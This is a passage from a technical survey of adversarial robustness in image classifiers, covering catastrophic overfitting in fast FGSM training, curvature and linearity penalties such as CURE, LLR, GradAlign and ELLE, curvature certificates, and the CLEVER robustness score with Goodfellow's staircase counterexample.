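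A model that classifies an input correctly after a full-size step is therefore not necessarily robust at 8/255, because an attacker may also stop at 2/255. Teymourian and colleagues plot a curve in which accuracy rises between 2/255 and 6/255, because FGSM at each size tests only the end of the step. The made-up margin above also rises, from −0.6 at 2/255 to 1 at 6/255.

Teymourian and colleagues attribute the pattern to a training attack that always has the same large size and varies little in direction. Training on it lowers the loss in only a few small regions of the box. Shortly before the collapse, the decision boundary begins to bend around both the image and its FGSM example, and then a band of errors appears between them. The region of correct predictions can grow larger around the FGSM example than around the image, which explains why a collapsed network may classify FGSM examples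 more accurately than clean images.

#### Choosing the size of the step

If a fixed step jumps over the dangerous region, a shorter one might land in it. SORA, which stands for second-order adaptive, estimates how far to go from two gradients that training computes anyway. Let g be the gradient at the start of the step, p its sign vector and g′ the gradient at the end. The ratio

v = ⟨p, g′⟩ / ‖g‖₁

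compares the slope of the loss at the end of the step with the slope at the start. It is 1 if the slope is constant and negative if the loss has passed its peak and started to fall. If the loss is quadratic along the step and the step had size α, the peak is at

α* = α / (1 − v)

This works exactly in the invented example when the loss is the negative of the margin. The loss rises at 1.2 per 1/255 at the image and falls at 2 per 1/255 after a step of 8/255, so v = −2/1.2 ≈ −1.67 and α* = 8/2.67 = 3. The margin does reach its minimum of −0.8 at 3/255.

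The practical version approximates α in the numerator with a constant of 0.02 (about 5.1/255) and caps the result at 2ε. It approximates v with a running average from earlier batches, so the step size depends on the general state of the network rather than on the current image. It begins from a random start and draws a separate step size between 0 and α* for each input value.

On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at its cap for nearly all of training, so the adaptive part had little effect there. It mattered on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset where other single-step methods collapse more easily. The table gives results at 8/255 for networks of the same design. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet, and AAER is a method that penalises attacked images with a lower loss than the originals.

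| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| AAER | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

Teymourian and colleagues used one setting of each method for all datasets, which favours a method designed to need no tuning. However, they report that they searched the other methods' settings and found none that worked on PathMNIST without much worse results on other datasets.

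Tests of SORA's components only partly support the idea that variety in the attack is what matters, because at least on PathMNIST, adapting the step size mattered far more than randomizing it. Removing the adaptive step size lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random choice of step size for each input value lowered it only to 45.4%.

PertAlign, the cosine between the same gradients g and g′, also provides an early warning because it drops when the loss surface becomes strongly curved. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged. Pan's cosine gave a longer warning, but it requires running PGD, whereas PertAlign adds almost no computation.

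### Why the network does not recover

A distorted loss surface describes what is wrong with a collapsed network but not why further training fails to repair it. Pan looks for the answer in the weights. He compared the current weights w with their moving average w̄, which the trainer updates after each batch:

w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w

This average reflects roughly the last 2,000 batches, or about five epochs. The network with averaged weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46% while the current network collapsed. Pan evaluated networks on the straight line between the two sets of weights, recomputing the training attack for each. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole line, but on the lines he drew after the collapse, robustness fell by 69% to 77%.

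So there is no barrier between the robust and the collapsed network, and moving from one to the other hardly changes the training loss, as the two minima of Tramèr and colleagues would suggest. Training does not lead back to the robust network because the gradient of the training loss has almost no component in the direction that would restore robustness. Pan concludes that the weights drift along this direction like a random walk and that averaging cancels most of the drift.

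I find the flat path more convincing than the random walk. Random drift should cancel in the average, but Pan reports that under plain FGSM training, which these measurements used, the drift has a persistent direction and eventually moves the average too. In published training records from several methods, the averaged network also collapsed in 4 of 11 CIFAR-10 runs, 6 to 24 epochs after the current network did, and in all 9 CIFAR-100 runs he could check. Something must push the weights towards the degenerate solution, and a nearly flat training loss does not show what it is.

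#### The backdoor account

Zhao and colleagues propose a possible explanation based on backdoors. A network with a backdoor classifies normal images correctly but gives a predetermined answer when an image contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. An FGSM perturbation can act like a trigger because it is computed from the correct label and can carry information about that label. A network that learns to use this information can classify the attacked image without relying on what the image shows. Such perturbations lower the training loss, so training favors networks that keep producing them.

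The best evidence comes from an experiment at 16/255, in which Zhao and colleagues tracked the average perturbation for each class and added a loss term that pushed individual perturbations away from it. Random-start FGSM then no longer collapsed, and its final accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.8% instead of 0%. They also found that collapsed networks contain weights far from the average size in their layer. Penalising these outliers prevented the collapse in all three runs and gave accuracies of 15.7% under AutoAttack and 74.8% on clean images. A standard penalty on the size of all weights did not prevent it.

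Other observations fit less well. If the perturbations contained a strong trigger for each class, perturbations for different classes should be easy to tell apart. But their distributions overlapped almost completely in the collapsed network and were distinct in the stable one. Zhao and colleagues respond that the trigger is weak and makes up only a small part of the perturbation. It is also unclear whether a few weights are responsible. When Pan restored the weight arrays that had changed most to their earlier values, PGD-10 accuracy rose from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. He used plain FGSM at 8/255 and restored whole arrays, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

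#### Concentrated gradients

Mehouachi and Jabari start from the observation that the collapse occurs with ℓ∞ training and not with ℓ2 training. The sign in FGSM gives every input value the same step, however small its derivative. They measure how many values matter with the participation ratio

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

which is 1 if a single entry of the gradient is nonzero and d if all d entries have equal size. The cosine of the angle between the FGSM direction and the gradient itself is √(PR₁/d). If a tenth of the 3,072 values carried the whole gradient equally, for example, this cosine would be about 0.32, and most of the length of an FGSM step would come from values with no effect on the linear estimate. Mehouachi and Jabari suggest that such concentrated gradients trigger the collapse. Their remedy measures the attack in an ℓp norm and lowers p when the gradient is concentrated, which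 gives less weight to the unimportant values.

Step length confounds the comparison between norms. Their ℓ2 training used ε = 32/255, or about 0.13, whereas an ℓ∞ step of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, nearly 14 times as much. Lowering p while keeping ε fixed also shortens the step. The ℓ2 networks may have avoided collapse simply because the loss is closer to linear over a short distance. This would agree with their finding that lower values of p prevent the collapse but give less robustness to ℓ∞ attacks.

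These accounts are mostly compatible, since they describe the same event in the space of images, in the weights and in the perturbations. The success of a remedy is little evidence for one account over another. Random noise, for instance, should help if the loss surface is distorted only near the training images, but also if the noise obscures a trigger.

### Resets and the FastAT benchmark

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their moving average when accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. He applies it to his own training method, which penalises differences between the model's scores for an image and for its attacked copy. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs of this method collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the other two averaged 50.7%. With resets, none of the four collapsed, and they averaged 50.45%.

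These totals overstate the effect of the resets, which occurred in only one of the four runs. Another run had collapsed in the version without resets, but this time it didn't collapse, even though no resets occurred. That difference must be due to chance, and Pan notes that merely adding measurements to a run can change whether it collapses. He calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

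Better evidence comes from the run that did need resets, which finished at 50.6% under AutoAttack. A single reset at a fixed epoch, chosen with hindsight, gave 50.0%. When Pan raised the threshold from 8 to 10 points, the reset came one epoch later, after the average had begun to deteriorate, and the run ended at 7.9%. So a reset can work, but only while the average is still robust. This is also why resets do not help plain FGSM training, which reached 38.3% with them and about the same without.

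Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compare more than twenty fast training methods under identical conditions, with three runs each and attacks of size 8/255. The table gives some of their results, plus results for Pan's method from his own paper. Accuracy under attack is measured with AutoAttack. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. NuAT penalises differences between clean and attacked scores across a whole batch. LIET tries to remove information about the label from the attack's starting point.

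| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, attacked | Tiny-ImageNet, attacked | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 |
| Random-start FGSM | 77.7% | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 |
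| Pan's method with resets | 79.7% | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% | 63 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 116 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 |

The benchmark averages the weights and keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, so the 37.3% for plain FGSM mostly reflects the network's state before a collapse. These precautions preserve much of the robustness, but they do not make the methods reliable. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation between runs was 5.3 points for random-start FGSM, compared with 0.4 for N-FGSM.

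Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. The averaged version of PGD is the fairer comparison, since averaging alone accounts for six points on CIFAR-10. The best single-step methods are about equal to that version on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 they take between a third and a little over half of the time. This speedup depends on settings that do not always carry over to other datasets. NuAT is among the best fast methods on CIFAR-10 but the worst in the benchmark on the other two datasets. On those two, Pan's method collapsed with the original weight on one of its penalties and needed a much smaller weight. Pan also helped to develop LIET and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be useful, and the code for one is public.

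The benchmark also shows that PGD can overestimate robustness. SSAT, which varies the step size to avoid catastrophic overfitting, has 51.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD but only 38.3% under AutoAttack. For most of the better methods, the gap is four to six points. One of the collapsed runs of Pan's method without resets had 25.6% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 7.6% under AutoAttack. GradAlign and ELLE, which directly penalise nonlinearity in the loss, are designed to prevent the distortion that causes such gaps.

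## Penalising curvature and departures from linearity

The gradient at an image can predict the loss 8/255 away only if the loss is close to linear over that distance. A gradient penalty does not directly enforce this linearity, and single-step training can destroy it. Four methods make linearity part of the training objective. CURE and LLR were proposed as alternatives to adversarial training, while GradAlign and ELLE stabilise training on single-step attacks. Most of the robustness reported for these methods has remained under stronger attacks. But all four estimate the departure from linearity from only a few points, so they can miss a departure elsewhere in the ball.

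### Curvature before and after adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, first measured how adversarial training changes the curvature of the loss. They trained a ResNet-18 normally on CIFAR-10, then for another 20 epochs on adversarial examples. Before and after the extra training, they estimated the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input values, at 100 test images. Each of the 3,072 eigenvalues is the curvature of the loss along one direction. A few were large in the original network, and the extra training reduced these sharply.

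The difference also appears in how much an attacker gains from taking more steps. At 4/255, the original network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After the adversarial training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. When the loss is nearly linear, one step raises it almost as much as twenty steps do. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call it somewhat paradoxical that simple attacks work almost as well as complex ones on the more robust network.

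### CURE

To connect curvature with robustness, they model the loss around an image as exactly quadratic:

ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + gᵀr + ½ rᵀHr

Here g is the gradient and H the Hessian at x. This model is the source of the lower bound on ℓ2 adversarial distance that Guo and colleagues quote, given earlier. It also gives an upper bound, because an attacker can always move along u, the direction of greatest curvature. The upper bound has the same formula as the lower one, with the slope along u in place of the full length of the gradient:

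(|gᵀu|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νξ/(gᵀu)²) − 1)

where ν is the largest eigenvalue and ξ is the loss gap. If the gradient points along u, the two bounds coincide. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and u was 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. With the numbers of the quadratic worked example (gradient 10, curvature 2,000, gap 1), the lower bound is 0.0270, and a cosine of 0.43 gives an upper bound of 0.0295. So if the loss really were quadratic, its gradient and largest curvature would nearly determine the adversarial distance. Both bounds shrink as the curvature grows.

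CURE, short for curvature regularization, penalises this curvature. The Hessian of a CIFAR-10 network has more than nine million entries, so the method only estimates its product with a vector z, from two gradients:

Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h

The average of ‖Hz‖² over random normal vectors z is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, but a good estimate of that average takes many vectors. CURE uses a single direction, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1, because the gradient tends to point where the curvature is high. Training then minimises

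ℓ(x) + λ ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

The second point, x + hz, is an FGSM example with a short step. FGSM training would lower the loss at this point, whereas CURE makes the gradient there match the gradient at the image.

#### Why the step has to be finite

The exact Hessian would be nearly useless for a ReLU network. Guo and colleagues show that, with two classes and as long as no unit switches on or off, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the cross-entropy is p(1 − p)s², where p is the probability of the correct class and s is the length of the margin's gradient. The exact Hessian therefore contains no information about what happens after a unit switches, and it vanishes as the network becomes confident. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prefer a finite step partly because it can cross a kink and measure the jump in the gradient.

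It is unclear how large their step is. They set h to 1.5 and give pixel values from 0 to 255, so the step changes each value by only 1.5/√3072 ≈ 0.03. If the values instead ranged from 0 to 1, the same h would change each by the equivalent of 6.9 on the 0 to 255 range, which fits their aim of measuring changes at a larger scale much better.

#### Results and later tests

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with attacks of 20-step PGD at 8/255.

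| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | PGD training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE reaches 83% of the robust accuracy of PGD training on the smaller network and 90% on the larger one. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it reaches 28.4% accuracy at 12/255 under 10-step PGD, compared with 33% for adversarial training. It needs only 20 more epochs of training on an existing network, with two backward passes per batch compared with about ten for strong adversarial training.

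The CURE network also had nearly the same eigenvalues as the adversarially trained one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature causes the robustness and is not a by-product of adversarial training. The experiment supports this but does not isolate curvature, because a network can also reduce the CURE penalty by shrinking all its gradients.

They checked for gradient masking. On the wide network, 100 steps of PGD left 41.1% accuracy and SPSA, an attack that does not use gradients, left 44.5%. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, later ran a stronger attack on the published CURE network. It targeted each wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 random starts, and left 37.6% accuracy. They measured 80.8% accuracy on clean images, not 83.1%, so they may have tested a different version of the network. Taken at face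 value, their result means that about nine tenths of the claimed robustness remained. The published PGD-trained network lost less, falling from 45.8% to 44.5%, so CURE's disadvantage grew from 4.4 to 7.0 points.

Qin and colleagues also trained a wide network with CURE themselves, using softplus units, a smooth version of the ReLU. It reached 45.4% under the same attack. They credit most of the improvement in their versions of earlier methods to a better learning-rate schedule.

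### LLR

CURE compares gradients at two points in one chosen direction. The local linearity regularizer (LLR) of Qin and colleagues searches the whole box for the point where the linear prediction is worst. Its measure is

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ⟨∇ℓ(x), δ⟩|

This is the largest linearization error around one image, whether the loss is above or below its linear approximation. Finlay and Oberman's ω(ε) is the largest error over all inputs, and it includes only cases where the loss is above the approximation.

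As with ω(ε), this limits the loss, because the linearization error is never more than γ(ε, x). For every δ in the box

ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + |⟨∇ℓ(x), δ⟩| + γ(ε, x)

If the right-hand side stays below log 2 ≈ 0.69 for every δ, the network classifies the whole box correctly.

Qin and colleagues measured γ in networks they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10 and robust accuracy was 0%. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%.

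#### The training procedure

For each batch of images, LLR does the following:

1. Choose a random starting point δ in the box.
2. Take a few gradient steps that increase the linearization error, moving δ back into the box after each one. Call the result δ*.
3. Update the weights to reduce ℓ(x) + λ · (linearization error at δ*) + μ |⟨∇ℓ(x), δ*⟩|.

The last term limits the slope only along δ*, whereas the bound needs a limit on the slope in every direction. Qin and colleagues argue that a small γ mostly takes care of this, because cross-entropy bends wherever the scores change quickly. For cross-entropy they prove that

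|⟨∇ℓ(x), δ⟩| ≤ √( (2/p) · (γ(ε, x) + e) )

where p is again the probability of the correct class and e is the size of the error in a quadratic approximation of the loss. With p = 0.9, γ = 0.1 and e = 0, the right side is 0.47. The bound on the loss is then 0.11 + 0.47 + 0.10 = 0.68, just low enough to guarantee a correct prediction. In practice, nobody knows e.

In their experiments, removing the slope term lowered robust accuracy from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet.

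#### Results

The next table compares wide ResNets with softplus units that Qin and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. Both attacks use perturbations of size 8/255. The stronger attack targets every wrong class, and they also used it on the published CURE network.

| Training | Clean | 20 gradient-sign steps | Attack on every wrong class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 85.1% | 56.8% | 48.8% |
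| TRADES | 87.4% | 51.6% | 49.5% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 48.6% | 45.4% |
| LLR | 86.8% | 54.2% | 51.1% |

PGD training does best under the weaker attack and LLR under the stronger one. The stronger attack lowers accuracy by 8.0 points for PGD training but only 3.1 for LLR, as one would expect if LLR makes the loss easier for an attacker to follow. With a deeper network, LLR reached 52.8%, compared with 52.6% for the published TRADES network under the same attack, so it matched the best earlier result without clearly improving on it. Qin and colleagues used a much stronger attack than 20-step PGD, which leaves less room for a later test to correct LLR's figure than there was with CURE.

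On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR had 47.0% accuracy under attack and PGD training had 39.7%, although LLR used two search steps per batch and PGD training used 30. LLR took 7 hours to train and PGD training took 36 on the same hardware. These accuracies come from only 1,000 test images, and the attacks did not target each of the 1,000 classes in turn because that would have taken too long. At 16/255 the advantage disappeared. LLR then needed ten search steps and scored 6.1% under attack and 51.2% on clean images, compared with 6.3% and 64.1% for PGD training. Qin and colleagues doubt that robustness at 16/255 is a sensible goal, because attacks of that size visibly changed what some of the images showed.

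### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, use linearity to keep FGSM training from failing. FGSM finds the worst point in the box if the gradient is constant there, so their method, GradAlign, adds the penalty

1 − cos( ∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η) )

to the loss on FGSM examples. Here η is a random point in the box, and the cosine is 1 when the two gradients have the same direction. The penalty ignores their lengths, so a network cannot reduce it by shrinking its gradients, as it can with CURE.

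They found that this cosine collapses along with robustness during catastrophic overfitting. In one epoch of FGSM training at 8/255, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 while accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%. To find the cause, they trained a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, which collapsed in the same way. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified small pixel noise. Setting this filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

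Linearity also explains much of the benefit of random starts. Clipping after a random start shortens the perturbation, and the linear estimate is more accurate over a shorter distance. At ε = 8/255, perturbations from the recommended random-start method have about the same average ℓ2 length as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with this 7/255 step, using early stopping and no randomness, and got 45.4% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 45.6% for random starts and 36.4% for the full step of 8/255.

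With GradAlign, FGSM training did not collapse at any perturbation size tested on CIFAR-10, up to 32/255. Against a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, the resulting models were nearly as accurate as PGD-trained ones, though a gap remained at larger perturbation sizes. The penalty requires double backpropagation, which roughly triples FGSM training time.

### ELLE

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoid this cost by using only values of the loss. If a function is linear, its value at a point between two others is the weighted average of their values. Their method, ELLE, draws two random points x_a and x_b in the box and a random α between 0 and 1, and penalises

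| ℓ((1 − α)x_a + αx_b) − (1 − α)ℓ(x_a) − αℓ(x_b) |²

For a smooth loss, the quantity between the bars is about ½α(1 − α) times the second derivative along x_a − x_b, so ELLE penalises curvature without computing a Hessian. It needs three extra forward passes. In the paper's timings, FGSM training took 5.1 minutes, ELLE 6.3 and GradAlign 15.9. A variant, ELLE-A, applies the full penalty when the measured error is unusually large, then lets the penalty's weight decay.

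#### The methods under AutoAttack

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared all four ideas as additions to single-step training on CIFAR-10. Their version of LLR replaces the search with one random point, so the LLR and CURE results are not re-tests of the original networks. Networks trained with FGSM and no penalty had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | 8/255, clean | 8/255, AutoAttack | 16/255, clean | 16/255, AutoAttack |
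| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLR, one random point | 75.0% | 42.2% | 42.8% | 16.9% |
| CURE | 77.7% | 43.6% | 52.5% | 18.3% |
| GradAlign | 80.5% | 44.7% | 44.4% | 17.5% |
| ELLE | 80.1% | 42.8% | 59.7% | 18.3% |
| ELLE-A | 79.8% | 44.3% | 59.2% | 18.0% |
| 10-step PGD | 79.1% | 47.0% | 59.6% | 24.8% |

The claim that these penalties prevent a collapse is well supported, and the robustness they preserve is mostly real. Their gap to PGD training again grows with the perturbation size, from 2–5 points at 8/255 to 6–8 points at 16/255.

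Whether the penalties are worth the extra training time is less clear. In the FastAT benchmark, Pan and Yao measured GradAlign's accuracy under AutoAttack at 48.0% on CIFAR-10, 25.4% on CIFAR-100 and 17.9% on Tiny-ImageNet. N-FGSM, which only adds noise, came within one percentage point of GradAlign on all three datasets and took about a third of its time on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took even longer than PGD training.

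The penalties help more at perturbation sizes where noise alone fails. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a wide ResNet for 200 epochs at 26/255, and N-FGSM ended with 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD while ELLE kept 14.3%. At 8/255, N-FGSM was better, with 41.9% against 39.4%. These results fit *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021), whose experiments on a simple network suggest that high local linearity may be enough to prevent the collapse but is not necessary.

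### Errors that the search misses

The bound behind LLR is proven for the true maximum error γ, but training and testing use the largest error that a search finds, which cannot exceed γ. If the search returns 0.1 and the true maximum is 2, the computed limit of 0.68 on the loss is wrong, and the image may have an adversarial example. Adversarial training has the same weakness, since PGD can miss the worst loss.

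Qin and colleagues showed how much the search matters by training two CIFAR-10 networks with the linearization penalty alone, one with a single search step and one with two.

| Search steps | Clean | Strongest attack, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 93.0% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 90.5% | 44.5% |

One step evidently left large errors unpenalised. Two steps lowered γ on test images, measured with 50 steps, to about that of a network adversarially trained with 20 steps. Adversarial training with two steps gave 0%, so searching for nonlinearity seems to need fewer steps than searching for the highest loss. But the method gives no way to tell beforehand how many steps a new network or a larger ε will need.

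Random points can miss even more. Suppose the loss curves along only one direction, a pattern of signs across all 3,072 values, with second derivative H. An attacker who moves every value by ε along this pattern adds ½ · 3072 · Hε² to the loss. The deviation that ELLE measures, averaged over its random points and α, is Hε²/18, about 28,000 times smaller. Catastrophic overfitting is usually easier to detect than this. For example, the edge-detecting filter in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's small network reacted strongly to random noise, so a random point was enough to reveal it.

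Even so, ELLE appears to have failed in one of Pan and Yao's runs. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 32.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, which fits two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%. Under 50-step PGD, the average was 47.2% and the standard deviation 8.8 points, which would put the failed run at about 37%. Such a large gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is a strong sign of gradient masking, which the penalty is meant to prevent. The penalty's weight may have been unsuitable. Teymourian and colleagues used the recommended value of 1,000 and warn that too high a value can make the network's weights overflow.

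### Proved bounds on curvature

A proof that limits the curvature everywhere in the ball would remove the need for a search. Suppose the margin at an image is m, its gradient has length G, and no second derivative of the margin anywhere in the ball is below −C. After a move of ℓ2 length r, the margin is then at least m − Gr − ½Cr². It stays positive, and the prediction correct, for every

r < (√(G² + 2Cm) − G) / C

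as long as r stays inside the ball. This is the lower bound from CURE with C in place of the eigenvalue ν and m in place of the loss gap. CURE measures the curvature at the image and assumes that it is the same everywhere, so its bound is only an estimate. With a proved C, the bound becomes a certificate. Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi proposed certificates based on curvature in 2020.

For a small smooth network, C can be computed from the weights. If the margin is Σⱼ aⱼ s(wⱼ · x + bⱼ), with one layer of softplus units s, its Hessian is Σⱼ aⱼ s″(wⱼ · x + bⱼ) wⱼwⱼᵀ. Since s″ lies between 0 and ¼, the curvature at any image is at most the largest eigenvalue of ¼ Σⱼ |aⱼ| wⱼwⱼᵀ.

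With more layers, the bound has to combine the steepest slope and the sharpest bend of every layer, even if no single image produces them all at once, so it can be far above the true curvature. In the quadratic example, with G = 10 and m = 1, the true C of 2,000 certifies a distance of 0.027. If the proof only shows that C is at most 200,000, the certified distance for the same network falls to 0.0031.

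In a ReLU network, a unit's slope jumps from 0 to 1 where the unit switches on, so no finite C holds on a ball that contains such a kink. The smooth substitute log(1 + exp(βt))/β approaches the ReLU as β grows, but its largest second derivative is β/4, so the bound gets worse as the approximation improves. Restricting the certificate to a ball in which no unit switches avoids the kinks, but in a large network such a ball may be far smaller than 8/255.

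Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hoped to use CURE to train provably robust networks. The certified distance depends on the proved bound C, which can stay large while the curvature measured at the training images falls, so training would have to reduce C itself. This is practical only if C can be computed quickly from the weights.

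## Safe distances, estimated and proved

A limit on the slope of the margin throughout a ball gives a safe distance, as a proved limit on its curvature does. If the margin at an image is m and its slope is at most L everywhere in the ball, the margin cannot reach zero within a distance of m/L. L is hard to find. CLEVER, a robustness score from 2018, estimates it from random samples, and the estimate can be far too low. Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing rely on a proof instead. Their certificates are valid but cover only short distances, and an attacker who makes a larger change can obtain a certificate for a wrong label.

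### How CLEVER estimates the steepest slope

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat one wrong class j at a time. Let mⱼ(x) be the score of the predicted class minus the score of class j. For an attacker with an ℓp limit, the prediction cannot change to j within a distance of

min( mⱼ(x) / Lⱼ , R ), where Lⱼ = max over ‖x′ − x‖p ≤ R of ‖∇mⱼ(x′)‖q

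and 1/p + 1/q = 1 as before. The result never exceeds R because Lⱼ limits the slope only inside the ball.

With the gradient norm at x in place of Lⱼ, this would be the first-order estimate. Taking the maximum over the ball makes the statement true for finite changes. But nobody can search the ball exhaustively, since a typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values. CLEVER samples the ball instead:

1. Draw 1,024 random points in the ball and compute the gradient norm at each.
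2. Keep the largest of these norms.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper end-point â as the estimate of Lⱼ.
5. Return min( mⱼ(x)/â , R ).

If the attacker will accept any wrong class, the score is the smallest result over all j. Weng and colleagues set R to 5.

The fourth step uses extreme value theory. By a classical theorem, the maximum of a large random sample, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families of distributions. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end, which suits gradient norms because they are bounded inside the ball. The fitted end-point can be higher than every norm in the sample, which is meant to allow for steeper points that the sampling missed. For every network, a statistical test did not reject the fitted distribution for the maxima in at least 93% of cases.

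The table compares the ℓ2 scores with the Carlini–Wagner attack on 100 ImageNet images per network, with random target classes.

| Network | Average CLEVER score | Average distance found by the attack | Images with a score above the attack's distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 | 2% |

Every image counted in the last column is a failure, even though the averages look reasonable, because the attack found an adversarial example inside the supposedly safe distance. Weng and colleagues point out that the scores for Inception-v3 were only slightly too high. The excess was larger on a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, where the average score was 0.599 and the average distance found by the attack was 0.262 when the target was the second most probable class.

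CLEVER avoids the error that made defensive distillation look strong. Distillation inflates the class scores, which multiplies the margin and its slope by about the same factor, so the ratio that CLEVER estimates hardly changes. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average CLEVER score from 0.072 to 0.130, while the distance found by the attack rose from 0.195 to 0.285.

Random sampling is poorly suited to finding the steepest slope in so many dimensions. A random point in a ball of radius 5 around an ImageNet input lies almost exactly 5 away from it, but typically only 5/√150,528 ≈ 0.013 away along any one chosen direction. The attack on Inception-v3 moved about 0.6 in a single direction. If the slope rises only along that direction, and only after the first 0.3, for example, none of the 512,000 samples is likely to come near the steep part.

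### The staircase function

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the panda example, showed how completely the sampling can fail. His counterexample in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) takes an undefended network and first passes each input value through a staircase function:

h(x) = ⌈cx⌉ / c

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With c = 255, the steps match the levels of an 8-bit image file, so an ordinary image passes through unchanged. An adversarial example saved in that format does too, so the network is about as vulnerable as before. But h is flat everywhere except at its jumps, and a random point lands on a jump with probability zero. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, which makes the estimate of L zero, and CLEVER returns its highest possible score, R.

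Goodfellow also replaces each jump in the staircase with a steep ramp, which makes the maximum slope finite, but sampling can still miss it. This answers the possible objection that CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite maximum slope, which the original staircase lacks.

A one-dimensional version shows the odds. Let the input be a single value x between 0 and 1, and let the undefended model have the margin 0.5 − x. At x = 0 the nearest error is at a distance of 0.5. Now insert a staircase of 255 steps whose ramps together cover a millionth of the interval. The staircase still has to climb from 0 to 1, and it climbs only on the ramps, so their slope is a million. A single random sample misses the ramps with probability 0.999999, and 500,000 samples all miss them with probability

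0.999999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻⁰·⁵ ≈ 0.61

In that case the score is R = 1, so the whole interval counts as safe, although the model gets about half of it wrong. In the other 39% of cases, at least one sample hits a ramp, the largest observed slope is a million, and the estimated safe distance is 0.5/1,000,000. This is a correct lower bound, but it is too small to be useful. If the ramps are one tenth as wide, the probability that every sample misses them rises to 0.95.

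An image gives the sampler more chances to hit a ramp. If each of 3,072 values passes through its own staircase, one sample can hit a ramp in any of them, so the ramps have to be about 3,072 times narrower to keep the odds of a hit the same. In exact arithmetic, they can be made that narrow.

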